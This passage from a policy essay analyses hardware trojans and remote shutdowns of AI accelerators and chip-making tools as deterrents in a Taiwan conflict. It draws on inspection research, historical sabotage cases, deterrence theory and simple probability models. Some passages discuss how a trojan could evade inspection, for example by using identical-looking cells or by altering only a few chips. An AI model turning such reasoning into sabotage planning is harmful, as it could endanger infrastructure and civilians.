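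Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in more advanced generations, but they base this prediction on four chips, the newest of which is several generations older than the H100. They also found that designers can reduce the problem by avoiding cells that look alike, which increased the area of the 28-nanometer chip by only 0.013%. This would help Nvidia check TSMC's work, but a Chinese buyer has no say in which cells Nvidia uses and would need more expensive imaging, such as the kind that shows doping.

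Inspectors increasingly use AI for this work. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes neural networks used to look for trojans in pictures of chips, and others used to reconstruct a chip's layout from microscope images. Training these networks takes many pictures, and taking chips apart layer by layer is so slow and expensive that a single organisation struggles to collect enough. Federated learning would let several laboratories train a shared network without handing over their pictures. The Chinese government could also tell its laboratories to share their pictures.

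A buyer with a reconstructed layout would depend less on the designer's file, but would still have to work out what billions of transistors do and whether any of them have no good reason to be there. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) tested AI detectors on a similar problem. Leading detectors failed to find trojan-like patterns hidden in realistic designs, which are far larger than the usual academic test cases. The patterns were harmless imitations. The detectors were specialised programs from 2025 or earlier, and today's general-purpose AI models might do better.

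Researchers who study arms-control agreements for AI face the same difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state might put backdoors in chips during production, and suggests that the parties examine each other's designs and test finished chips. Baker and colleagues propose taking apart and scanning a random sample of chips. They list checking a scanned layout against its design description as an open problem, and say that such problems had received little or no work by early 2025. Security engineers can usually trust either the designer or the manufacturer, but an arms-control inspector may be able to trust neither.

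### How many examinations would it take?

A buyer with many chips can afford to fail many times. Suppose that each thorough examination has a 5% chance of finding the trojan, and that the examinations are independent. The chance that 50 of them all miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

If each examination had a 5% chance of finding the trojan and Chinese laboratories did ten examinations a year, the trojan would have a 60% chance of staying hidden for one year but only an 8% chance of staying hidden for five. The 5% is invented, since nobody has published a realistic figure for an AI accelerator. After one discovery, the examiners would know where to look on every other chip of that model.

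The result depends heavily on the examinations being independent. If every laboratory takes the same kind of picture and the trojan consists of cells that look identical in such pictures, 50 examinations are no better than one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the trojan is of this invisible kind, and that otherwise each examination has a 10% chance of finding it. The average chance per examination is still 5%, but 50 examinations now find the trojan only about half the time:

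0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 0.50.

Another 50 checks of the same kind would add almost nothing, so the buyer would do better to try a different method, such as imaging the chip's doping or measuring its power use. Baker and colleagues also suggest running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, since two trojans are unlikely to activate in the same way at the same time. Comparing the outputs could reveal corrupted results, but only once a trojan was active.

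The calculation also assumes that every chip has the trojan. If only 2% do, and the examiners choose chips at random, the chance that an examination finds it falls from 5% to 0.1%, and 50 examinations have only about a 5% chance of success. Even a method that never missed a trojan would succeed only 64% of the time, because all 50 chips might be clean.

A saboteur could therefore keep the trojan hidden by altering only a few chips, but disabling those few would remove little computing power. They could still interrupt large training runs until the operators removed them. Mixing altered and clean chips would also give examiners a new way to find the trojan, because if they happened to compare an altered chip with a clean one of the same model, they could see the difference without a design file.

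### The Syrian radar and other reported cases

The best-known story about a hidden kill switch is unproven. On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building, and Syria's supposedly state-of-the-art radar gave no warning. According to Adee's May 2008 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, the kill-switch theory came from military and technology bloggers, who speculated that someone had built a backdoor into the radar's commercial processors and used a coded signal to disable them.

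Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in 2009 that early accounts had attributed the radar's failure to jamming. An anonymous American semiconductor executive said he had direct knowledge of the operation and that Americans had supplied the disabling technology to Israeli intelligence. Markoff could not verify this. Bentham's Gaze's *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips* (2018) still called the story a rumour.

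The story's wide circulation is not evidence for it. David Lindahl of the Swedish Defence Research Agency pointed out that Israel would have reason to use a kill switch if it had one, and to spread the rumour if it didn't (De Luce, 2011, *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage*). Lindahl and other specialists told De Luce that there was no evidence of remote kill switches in any weapons except nuclear ones, which have openly acknowledged locks against unauthorised launch.

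A second story in Adee's article comes from an anonymous American defence contractor, who said that a European chipmaker had built a remote kill switch into its processors so that France could disable military equipment that fell into hostile hands. *IEEE Spectrum* could not confirm this story, which is no better supported than the first.

The evidence for sabotaged chips in the Cold War is better, although it comes mainly from people involved. In 1981 France told the United States about a KGB officer who had handed over thousands of documents on Soviet technology theft, including a list of what the KGB still wanted. Gus Weiss, then on the National Security Council staff, proposed supplying those items in versions that would later fail. Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier*, an article for the CIA's journal, that "contrived computer chips" reached Soviet military equipment and that the Soviets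 never detected the programme. According to Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004), the chips were designed to pass acceptance tests and then fail from time to time.

Weiss was describing the success of his own idea and could not easily have known everything the Soviets noticed. The chips also seem to have been defective products rather than trojans with a trigger. A former federal prosecutor, again speaking anonymously, told Markoff about a case closer to a trojan. He said that in the early 1980s the US Justice Department and an intelligence agency altered the hardware of a computer being shipped to Russia through Canada, so that it would work erratically and they could disable it remotely.

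In both Cold War cases, the Americans knew who would receive the goods before altering them, but they would usually learn who had received smuggled AI chips only after the sale, if at all.

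## Can a secret ability to disable chips deter anyone?

A secret ability to disable chips cannot deter a government that doesn't know about it. Revealing the ability might deter a rival, but a claim without proof sounds like a bluff, and proof can show the rival how to protect itself. A hidden trojan is therefore mainly useful for depriving a rival of computing power once a war has begun. Options the rival already knows about are more likely to prevent the war, though even they may not be enough when Taiwan is at stake.

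### The invisible Doomsday Machine

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a Doomsday Machine that would kill all life on Earth after any American nuclear attack. Because the Soviets have kept the machine secret, it doesn't deter a rogue American general from ordering an attack. When the Soviet ambassador describes the machine, another American general dismisses it as "an obvious commie trick".

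Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) explains why clandestine capabilities are hard to use for deterrence. A government that hides a capability deters nobody with it. If the government only says that it has the capability, the adversary will probably not believe it. If it demonstrates the capability, the adversary may develop a countermeasure, which would make the capability less useful for both fighting and deterring.

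Telling the world about the machine would have solved the problem in the film, since the machine would have worked just as well. Disclosure is harder in Green and Long's real example. The United States allegedly has cyber and electronic methods of stopping North Korean missiles before launch, and North Korea could repair the weaknesses they exploit if it learned of them. An embedded off-switch resembles the film's machine, because a rival can study the whole design and still be unable to sign a licence. A trojan is more like the anti-missile methods, because a rival that learned how it worked could take steps to counter it.

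According to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020), the Soviet Union later built a real counterpart to the Doomsday Machine, called Perimeter, and kept it secret for some time. Mahnken also quotes Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, on secret weapons: "There's no deterrence in a black program."

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, stated the Pentagon's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Applied to chips, that policy would have the Pentagon declare off-switches to deter adversaries and keep trojans secret for use in war.

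### When a secret is worth giving up

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that whether a government should reveal a secret capability depends largely on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary can respond. A government can risk revealing a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and the adversary would need years to counter it. It should hide one that it could not replace and that the adversary could counter quickly.

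Two cases from the 1980s illustrate these extremes. After the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted their air defence communications. The United States had other sources of this kind, and changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets. But the administration gave Moscow no hint of Canopy Wing, an alleged programme for disrupting Soviet command systems, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. Outsiders know about Canopy Wing from East German intelligence sources.

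Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which Austin Long describes in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s, tracking gave Washington a warning of major war that it could get in few other ways. American officials also thought the Soviets could easily fix the weakness, so they guarded the secret closely. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy then revealed the secret to the Soviets, who built missiles with a much longer range and kept the submarines near home, where they could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

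By the 1980s, American officials were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they learned a lot about how the US Navy found them. Navy chiefs began to discuss the subject openly in Congress. A former policymaker told researchers that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb.

Long considers this openness fairly effective, but its effect is hard to isolate. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, reviewed American statements from 1970 to 1985 and found that they had implied the US Navy would attack the missile submarines in a war. Moscow therefore probably learned little about American intentions when Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, said so explicitly in January 1986. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that the Soviets already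 preferred to defend waters near home, and longer-range missiles let them do so. The Walker case is better evidence because it shows a capability losing much of its value soon after the adversary learned of it, but neither case shows that revealing a secret prevented a war.

By Green and Long's standards, a trojan is a poor candidate for disclosure. Washington has no other known way to stop smuggled accelerators already running in China, so it could not easily replace a trojan it had revealed. China could respond by isolating its data centers and examining its chips.

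*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses another danger of disclosure, which is that it can spread the technology. In this exchange, Allison and Herzog respond to the 2020 article, and Green and Long reply. The danger seems considerable with trojans. A government that proved it could stop accelerators with a hidden circuit would show every other government that the method works, and the United States has far more accelerators to lose than China does.

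### Better for winning than for warning

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) concludes that cyber operations are "far better suited for winning than warning". A nuclear power can let its enemies count its missiles, because knowing about a missile barely helps them stop it. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and allowed satellites to observe its bases. But a cyber operation depends on a weakness that the victim has overlooked, so a warning detailed enough to be believed also shows the victim what to repair, while a vague warning looks like a bluff.

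One example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the weaknesses it used within weeks of its discovery.

Gartzke and Lindsay allow for an exception when an attacker has put wirelessly activated implants in hardware that is hard to reach. The victim may be unable to remove the implants in time, so the attacker could reveal them to extract concessions. A chip trojan comes close to this case because nobody can patch it once the chip is made. This is the best theoretical case for using a trojan to deter anyone, since China could not replace hundreds of thousands of accelerators during a crisis that lasted a few weeks.

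But China would not have to replace the chips if it could keep the trigger from reaching them, for example by disconnecting its data centers and loading no new software or data. A built-in timer needs no outside signal, but it is a poor deterrent because it would disable the chips even if China did not invade.

Even a successful disclosure might only postpone the invasion. Long argues that revealing a capability in a crisis usually achieves little unless the government can secure a lasting political gain, because the adversary can back down, repair its weaknesses and return two years later. China might not need to repair the chips. If its computing power doubled every nine months and all the new chips were clean, the infected ones would provide only about 16% of the total after two years.

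Secrecy can also make a capability less useful in war. Mahnken recounts that the French army developed an early machine gun, the *mitrailleuse*, so secretly in the 1860s that it had little chance to learn how best to use it. The gun had minimal impact on the Franco-Prussian War. Today the Pentagon tells only a few people about its most sensitive programmes. Green and Long quote a wargamer who called such capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players have to trust that they exist and will work. The officers planning to defend Taiwan might therefore not know about a trojan, and those who did would struggle to rely on it.

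### A model of what the attacker believes

Suppose an attacker expects to gain B from an invasion, after subtracting all the ordinary costs of the war. It would lose a further L if the defender succeeded in disabling its chips or the fabs it hoped to capture, and it thinks that this has probability q. Its expected gain from invading is

B − qL,

so the threat deters it only if qL is greater than B, or in other words if

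q > B / L.

With B = 30 and L = 100, the threshold is 0.3. The table applies this to four invented situations.

| What the attacker knows | Its estimate, q | Expected loss, qL | Does it invade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a secret implant that would work 90% of the time | Near 0 | Near 0 | Yes |
| The defender has just announced the implant | 0.7 | 70 | No |
| A year has passed since the announcement | Lower | About 29 | Yes |
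| The defender has a known shutdown that seems 60% likely to work | 0.6 | 60 | No |

The secret implant is bad for both sides. The attacker invades expecting to gain 30, but its true expected result is 30 − 0.9 × 100 = −60. It would not have invaded if it had known about the implant, and the defender has to fight a war that disclosure could have prevented.

The announced implant deters only for a while. The third row shows what happens if the expected loss falls by a fifth every three months because inspection lowers q and replacing chips lowers L. The loss goes from 70 to 56, 45, 36 and then 29, which is below the threshold after a year. The known shutdown deters for as long as the attacker finds no way around it.

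If B is greater than L, none of these options deters. With B = 120 and L = 100, q would have to exceed 1.2, but a probability can't exceed 1. This may well be the case with Taiwan, if Roger Cliff is right about how much unification matters to China's leaders. L may also be small, because a war would cut off much of China's chip supply anyway.

Several threats can add up to deter an attacker if each would destroy something different. Three threats with expected losses of 12 each total 36, which is enough to deter an attacker with B = 30, although none would be enough alone. But blowing up a fab and switching off the EUV machines inside it would cause much the same loss, so the attacker wouldn't count it twice.

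Smugglers are easier to deter because they have less at stake. Suppose a Chinese company pays $40,000 for a smuggled accelerator that is worth $52,000 to it. The company gains $12,000 if the chip works, but locking the chip removes the full $52,000 of value. The company therefore does better not to buy if it thinks the chance that the chip will be useless is greater than 12,000 / 52,000, or about 23%.

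The estimate q combines judgments about whether the mechanism would work and whether anyone would use it. Holmes cites a similar formula from Henry Kissinger, who described deterrence as capability multiplied by will and by the adversary's belief in both. If Beijing were 95% sure that explosives could destroy Taiwan's fabs but saw only a 30% chance that anyone would set them off, q would be 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. If the threshold were 0.3, the threat would narrowly fail to deter.

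### Which options could a rival believe?

| Option | Can the holder show that it works? | Would the rival expect the holder to use it? | How could the rival respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV shutdown | Only partly | Probably, especially if it is reversible | Cut the data link and collect spare parts |
| Destroying the fabs | It hardly needs to | Doubtful | Try to seize the fabs first |
| Chip licences | Yes, in daily use | Probably, since refusing permission is enough | Buy other chips or attack the licence system |
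| Hardware trojan | Not without helping the rival find it | Probably, in a war | Isolate, examine and replace the chips |

Knowing about the EUV shutdown would not in itself let China run the machines without ASML. But ASML cannot show how reliable the shutdown is without using it. It could switch off a machine at its own site in front of witnesses, which would prove that the command works but not that it would reach a fab in Taiwan during an attack. A test in Taiwan would be more convincing, but it would interrupt TSMC's production and might reveal something about the signal to Chinese intelligence. ASML does not need a test like this to show that the machines depend on its parts and engineers, because its staff service the machines all the time.

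Explosives or missiles can clearly wreck a fab, but Beijing may doubt that Taipei would destroy its own leading industry. Demonstrating the explosives would not remove that doubt.

*Broken Nest* proposed an automatic trigger to overcome this doubt. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) offers a less drastic way to show resolve. In its mathematical model, a defender commits in advance to how it will spend money on costly signals in a crisis, but stays free to fight or back down. The commitment could be a law, an established plan or an automated algorithm. In the model, this improves the defender's position and makes war less likely.

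Taiwan could, for example, pass a law that funded specified demolition preparations at each stage of a crisis. This would show that it took the threat seriously without forcing it to destroy anything. It is uncertain how far the result applies here, because the model is about a defender deciding whether to fight, not a country deciding whether to destroy its own factories.

A licence system would give the most convincing evidence that remote disablement works. Every accelerator would stop whenever its permission ran out, so customers and foreign engineers would see the mechanism work in ordinary use. The key holder could also demonstrate it by refusing permission for ten chips and restoring it the next day. To carry out the threat, the United States would only have to stop renewing permission. If several governments shared the key, though, Beijing might expect some of them to keep renewing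 it. The larger weakness is that no accelerator with such a switch is known to exist, so the United States cannot yet demonstrate one.

It is easier to believe that Washington would use a trojan than that Taipei would destroy its fabs, at least if the trojan is only in Chinese data centers, because stopping those data centers would hurt the United States much less than wrecking the chip industry would hurt Taiwan. But a trojan's owner cannot routinely demonstrate that it works, as the operator of a licence system can, because examiners could study the first chip that stopped for clues to the trojan.

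### Hinting at a capability while hiding how it works

Some strategists think a government can get part of the deterrent effect without giving up the secret. Holmes suggests revealing what a weapon can do while concealing the technical details.

The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets know that it could build aircraft that radar had difficulty detecting, but fed them misleading information about how the technology worked. The KGB documents that had led to the supply of sabotaged chips reportedly helped the Americans tailor this deception too. In 1988 the CIA reported that what the Soviets knew about stealth had helped them anticipate future threats, but that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Green and Long say that the partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence. The CIA's assessment supports the claim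 that the secret survived, but the CIA did not measure whether Moscow had become more cautious.

Stealth also had an advantage over a trojan because the Soviets did not have the aircraft they were trying to understand. A Chinese company with 10,000 infected accelerators has 10,000 copies of the mechanism, and a hint that it exists would give the company a reason to start taking the accelerators apart.

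Hints are also easy to fake. In 1955 the Soviet air force flew its few M-4 bombers over an aviation parade in a way meant to make the fleet look much larger. Mahnken recommends that the United States sometimes hint at capabilities it doesn't have, to complicate an enemy's planning. But an adversary who expects bluffs will discount true hints.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that American chips contain a trojan. It also thinks that Washington would drop a hint half the time if there were a trojan and 40% of the time if there weren't. After hearing a hint, Beijing should raise its estimate only to

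(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

That is well below the threshold of 0.3 in the earlier example, even if the trojan were certain to work.

In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) propose a hint that is harder to fake, in which a government privately shows its rival one real weakness in the rival's computers and lets the rival repair it. Giving up a valuable tool shows that the government is serious and suggests that it has others at least as good. Because the warning is private, the rival can also give in without public embarrassment.

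With chips, the United States might reveal a trojan in an older accelerator to suggest that newer ones contain trojans too. Suppose that a government with more trojans would make this sacrifice half the time, while one with no others would do so only 2% of the time. Starting again from 10%, Beijing's estimate that there are more should rise to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74, or 74%.

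Neuman and Poznansky say that the method requires a varied stock of weapons. Hidden circuits are difficult to stockpile because someone has to put each one into a design or a fab years before it is used. They also warn that revealing one tool may expose others that work in a similar way. Chinese laboratories would learn what kind of circuit to look for and which stage of production to suspect. Beijing could also publish the warning it had received privately, which would cause a scandal for the chip's maker.

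They don't expect such threats to settle the largest disputes either. They write that the United States would not give up Hawaii to prevent a power blackout. By the same reasoning, China would be unlikely to give up Taiwan to save its data centers. Swaggering might work better in a smaller dispute, where B is lower.

Others have looked at whether a government should wait for a crisis before revealing anything. Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, use a mathematical model of a crisis between two powers and find three situations in which revealing a secret capability makes sense:

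- A much stronger state can reveal it as a substitute for direct military pressure.
- A state facing an equally strong rival that is taking reckless risks can use it to make the rival reconsider.
- A state that has done badly in another war can use it to restore its reputation for strength.

Their example of a reckless rival is China imposing an air and sea quarantine on Taiwan. The United States could demonstrate a previously hidden technology instead of sending aircraft carriers and bombers, giving Chinese leaders time to reconsider. This would work only if the demonstration changed those leaders' estimate of the military balance. A trojan might not do that, because disabling AI chips in Chinese data centers would not break a quarantine unless China's forces relied on those chips.

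The model shows when revealing a secret would be rational under its assumptions, but not how often the tactic has worked. Jensen and colleagues warn that pressure to reveal can cause escalation or give the adversary time to find a countermeasure. Mahnken thinks a weapon newly revealed in a crisis is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for a conflict, and that disclosure in peacetime is likely to be more effective. Peacetime disclosure suits the EUV shutdown, since China could not quickly end its dependence on ASML, but it suits a trojan poorly because China would have years to examine and replace its chips.

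### Was the ASML story a deliberate hint?

The 2024 press report that ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan looks like a partial disclosure, because Beijing could learn from it what ASML could do but not how. Mahnken lists "leaked" press stories among the ways states reveal capabilities, and cites a drawing of a nuclear torpedo that Russian television broadcast in 2015, supposedly by accident.

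No public evidence shows that anyone leaked the ASML story to deter China. The anonymous sources described private talks in which ASML had reassured the Dutch government. The story could also have come from an official who wanted to reassure a wider audience, or who simply talked to a reporter. The companies' refusal to comment is consistent with a deliberate hint, but companies often refuse to discuss customers' security.

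Whatever the motive, revealing the remote shutdown capability carried less risk than revealing a trojan would. If the shutdown failed, ASML could still withhold parts and engineers, and China had no other supplier of EUV machines. The main drawback was that the report gave China a reason to plan to cut the machines' data link early in an invasion.

The ASML story probably didn't change Beijing's estimate much, because TSMC's chairman had already said in 2022 that captured fabs would not work. Nobody has shown that China changed its plans because of the story. In the late Cold War, the United States combined selective leaks with military demonstrations, counter-intelligence and public statements, according to a chapter by Green and Long summarised in *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (2025). No public demonstration or official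 confirmation followed the ASML story. Either would make the threat more believable, but it would also remind ASML's other customers that the company might be able to stop their machines too.

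## Which options are more likely to widen a conflict?

Destroying Taiwan's fabs would do by far the most harm to countries outside the war, but a hidden trojan seems more likely to cause unintended escalation. Withholding service or chip licences is probably the safest option, because the government responsible can reverse the decision and the target knows whom to negotiate with. The reported EUV shutdown falls in between. Nobody is publicly known to have tried any of these options on AI chips or advanced fabs in a war, so the ranking rests on reasoning and comparisons with other weapons.

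| Option | Is it reversible? | Would the target know what happened and who did it? | Who else would suffer? | Is there pressure to act early? | Could a false alarm set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding parts and engineers | Yes, slowly | Yes | TSMC's customers, gradually | Little | Yes, but there is time to correct it |
| EUV shutdown | Perhaps | Probably, because of the press reports | TSMC's customers, within months | Yes, while the data link works | Yes, if officials misread a crisis |
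| Destroying the fabs | No | It would see the damage but might not know who did it | Most of the world | Strong, before soldiers arrive | Yes, especially with an automatic trigger |
| Refusing chip licences | Yes, quickly | Yes | Civilian users of the same chips | Little | Yes, but it is easy to undo |
| Setting off a trojan | Depends on the payload | Perhaps not at first | Civilian users, possibly in several countries | Strong, if the owner fears discovery | Yes, through an accidental trigger |

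If a fab blew up during an invasion, Beijing might not know whether Taiwanese engineers, an American missile or one of its own missiles had done it. A wrong guess could bring the United States into the war. McKinney and Harris warn that China might strike American forces first if it considered the United States an active belligerent. An American trojan carries the same danger, because Beijing might treat sabotage of data centers on the mainland as an American entry into the war, even if Washington triggered it without sending any ships.

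Some evidence suggests that governments would react more calmly than this. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a wargame in which 1,090 players each chose an action, heard any threats from the others and could then change course. Threats deterred players from cyber attacks about as often as from conventional ones. Booth and Reddie add that cyber operations may be less likely to escalate conflicts than people originally feared. But the game mainly measured whether threats worked, not how a government reacts to finding sabotage in its own data centers. They also point out that a state often cannot tell whether an intrusion is meant for spying, coercion or an imminent attack.

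### A rival that doesn't know its weakness

Gartzke and Lindsay examine a nuclear crisis in which one country has secretly hacked the other's nuclear command system. The hacker sees no need to back down because it knows the victim cannot use its weapons as planned. The victim also stands firm because it believes its weapons still deter. The hacker cannot correct this mistake without giving the victim a chance to repair the system, so both sides may end up in a war that the victim would have avoided if it had known about the hack.

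War is thought to be most likely if the victim never notices the hack. A victim that finds the hack but cannot fix it in time may make concessions, or it may use its weapons before it loses more of them. If it does fix the problem, the military balance returns to normal, but relations get worse because the victim has learned how hostile its rival is. Wrongly concluding that a hack occurred can have similar effects.

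The argument applies only partly to chips. A nuclear power's confidence in a crisis rests heavily on its missiles, but China does not use its data centers to threaten anyone. Secretly disabling them would leave Beijing dangerously overconfident only if its war plans relied on them, for instance to analyse intelligence or run cyber attacks. The loss would also be less urgent, because a government without its AI chips can still defend itself while it finds out what happened, whereas one that fears losing its nuclear weapons may have minutes to decide.

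The owner of a trojan could also be overconfident. Gartzke and Lindsay assume that a successful hack gives the attacker a real advantage, but a trojan's owner can never test it on the rival's chips. An American president who expected it to cripple China's forces might take a harder line than the facts justified. In wargames with 580 players about cyber attacks on nuclear systems, fear that their own systems were vulnerable did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. However, players who were overconfident in their cyber weapons similarly planned more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces.

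Secrecy could also cause trouble between allies. Gartzke and Lindsay note that a protector with a hidden advantage may take risks that alarm its allies, who do not know why it is confident. Japan, for example, might distance itself from an American policy that looked reckless, just when Washington was counting on Japanese bases.

### Using it before losing it

The second route to escalation starts when a government fears losing its weapon. Gartzke and Lindsay see this problem in Canopy Wing, the alleged programme against Soviet command systems. The United States could have used it only once, which encouraged planning for a massive attack instead of making threats.

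Suppose a war would cost a government 100, and using a hidden implant at the start would reduce the cost to 80. Using the implant now makes war certain. Waiting leaves a chance of peace, but if war does come, there is a probability r that the rival has already found the implant. Let q be the probability of war if the government waits. Striking now is better on average if

q > 80 / (80 + 20r).

If there is no risk of discovery (r = 0), the threshold is 1, so striking first is never worthwhile. If r is 0.5, it is worthwhile once the government thinks war is more than 89% likely. For an implant that would save 50 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 67%. The numbers are invented, but they show that fear of discovery alone can turn a weapon held in reserve into a reason to start a war, especially if the weapon is powerful and war already looks likely.

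The EUV shutdown also loses its value if the owner waits too long, because an invader can cut the data link. But stopping the machines does not start a war, and if the stop is reversible, using it too early loses only some production. Suppose a pause means a loss of 1 unit, an invader capturing working fabs means a loss of 50, and waiting creates a 50% chance that the link fails before anyone sends the command. The expected loss from waiting is 25 times the probability of an invasion, so pausing makes sense if that probability is above 4%.

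But if officials ordered a pause whenever the risk reached 4%, about 24 out of 25 pauses would prove unnecessary. Each pause would interrupt the world's supply of advanced chips, and Beijing might take it as a sign that Taiwan and its partners were preparing for war. Governments would probably wait for stronger evidence, at the risk of acting too late.

### The exploding pagers of 2024

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria, and hundreds of walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, had bought both kinds of device for its members without knowing that Israel had hidden explosives in them. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the pager attack.

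The Lebanese government said the two attacks killed 42 people, including at least 12 civilians. Estimates of the number injured range from 3,500 to 4,000. An unnamed Hezbollah official said the injuries had taken 1,500 fighters out of action.

American officials told Axios that Israel detonated the pagers when it did because it thought Hezbollah might be about to find the explosives, and one called it a "use it or lose it" moment. According to a former Israeli official, the original plan was to save the pagers for the opening of an all-out war. These sources were anonymous, and the Israeli government may have been ready to escalate anyway. Hours before the attack, its security cabinet had made returning residents to the country's north a goal of the war.

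The walkie-talkies are evidence that such pressure can stay weak for a long time. Retired Israeli agents told CBS that Hezbollah had been buying the rigged sets for about ten years before Israel used them. But once the pagers exploded, Hezbollah had good reason to open its other equipment, which probably explains why Israel set off the walkie-talkies the next day.

A wider war followed within days. Israel began a large bombing campaign on September 23, killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, on September 27 and invaded southern Lebanon on October 1. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in late November. Israel and Hezbollah had already been fighting across the border for almost a year, and Israel chose each of the later steps, so the pagers were not the only cause. But if the American officials were right, fear of discovery influenced when the larger war began.

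The analogy with AI chips breaks down in several ways:

- A trojan would stop computers, while the pagers killed and maimed people, including bystanders. A dead data center could still endanger patients if a hospital depended on it.
- Israel sold the rigged devices to one buyer. A trojan in a standard accelerator would reach customers in many countries.
- A pager has to receive outside signals to be useful, so Israel could always reach it. The owner of a data center can disconnect it.
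- Opening a pager's battery could have exposed the plot in minutes. Finding a trojan takes much more work, so its owner might feel less hurried.
- Hezbollah, already in a war with a stronger enemy, had limited means of retaliating. China has nuclear weapons and could attack American chips, satellites or bases in return.

### What a known shutdown invites

An invader that knows the chip-making tools can be shut down remotely has a reason to cut Taiwan's undersea cables and seize the fabs and their engineers in the first hours. Cutting the cables would affect Taiwan's 23 million people as well as TSMC.

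In an invasion, China would probably attack many of the same targets even if it didn't know about the shutdown. Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), expects China to open an invasion with a massive missile campaign, along with either cyber attacks or cuts to undersea cables. Knowing about the shutdown might therefore change the order of China's targets more than their number. It would matter more in a limited crisis, such as a blockade, when Beijing might otherwise leave the cables and the engineers alone.

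Preparations to destroy the fabs would create a similar incentive. If Beijing learned that TSMC would finish wiring its buildings with explosives in six months, officials who already wanted to invade could argue for doing it within five. McKinney and Harris see this kind of danger in another part of their plan, and want the United States to keep its forces near Taiwan until the threat of punishment is credible, because withdrawing earlier could give China a window to attack. If Taiwan publicised plans to hit fabs on the mainland, as they also suggest, China would likewise have one more reason to destroy Taiwan's missiles at the start of a war.

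Refusing chip licences creates less pressure to act first. China could not keep the chips running by attacking first, unless it stole the signing key or stockpiled licences beforehand. The key holder would not have to hurry either, because it could refuse a licence just as easily later.

### The cost of losing Taiwan's chips

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. China's economy would shrink by 11% and America's by 6.6%. South Korea would lose 23%, Japan 14.7% and the European Union 10.9%, even if none of them chose to fight. Bloomberg assumed that Taiwan would lose 40%, based on losses in other modern wars.

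These figures cover a whole war, not just the loss of the fabs. In the assumed scenario, the war lasts a year and stays in the Asia-Pacific without nuclear weapons, trade between the United States and China stops completely, and financial markets suffer a severe shock. The loss of Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's production capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. China would also stop exporting its own chips.

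Estimates change with the assumptions. In June, *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) put the global loss at just over 8%, also citing Bloomberg Economics. Germany would lose about 14%, roughly twice as much as the United States or China.

Estimates for a blockade are a closer guide to the effect of losing the fabs alone. An older Bloomberg estimate, described in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, assumed a blockade that cut off all of Taiwan's chips for a year but did less damage to trade, shipping and markets than a war would. It put the loss at 5% for the world, 8.9% for China and 3.3% for the United States. But the Semiconductor Industry Association put the loss to American output alone at 11% in a confidential report from 2022, according to Taiwan News. The association was lobbying for subsidies for American fabs that year, so it had an interest in a high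 estimate.

A rough calculation gives a lower figure for the direct damage. Industries that use chips as direct inputs account for 5.3% of the world's output, or almost $6 trillion a year. For its blockade scenario, Bloomberg now assumes that the loss of Taiwan's chips would cut production by 60% in advanced electronics and 30% in other industries that use chips. The direct loss would therefore be between

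0.3 × $6 trillion = $1.8 trillion and 0.6 × $6 trillion = $3.6 trillion

a year, or about 1.6% to 3.2% of world output. Suppliers and financial markets would add to this, while stockpiles would reduce it.

Bloomberg's analysts think that fighting in a war could damage the fabs or cut off their power and water even if no one demolished them, so demolition would add most of its cost after the first year.

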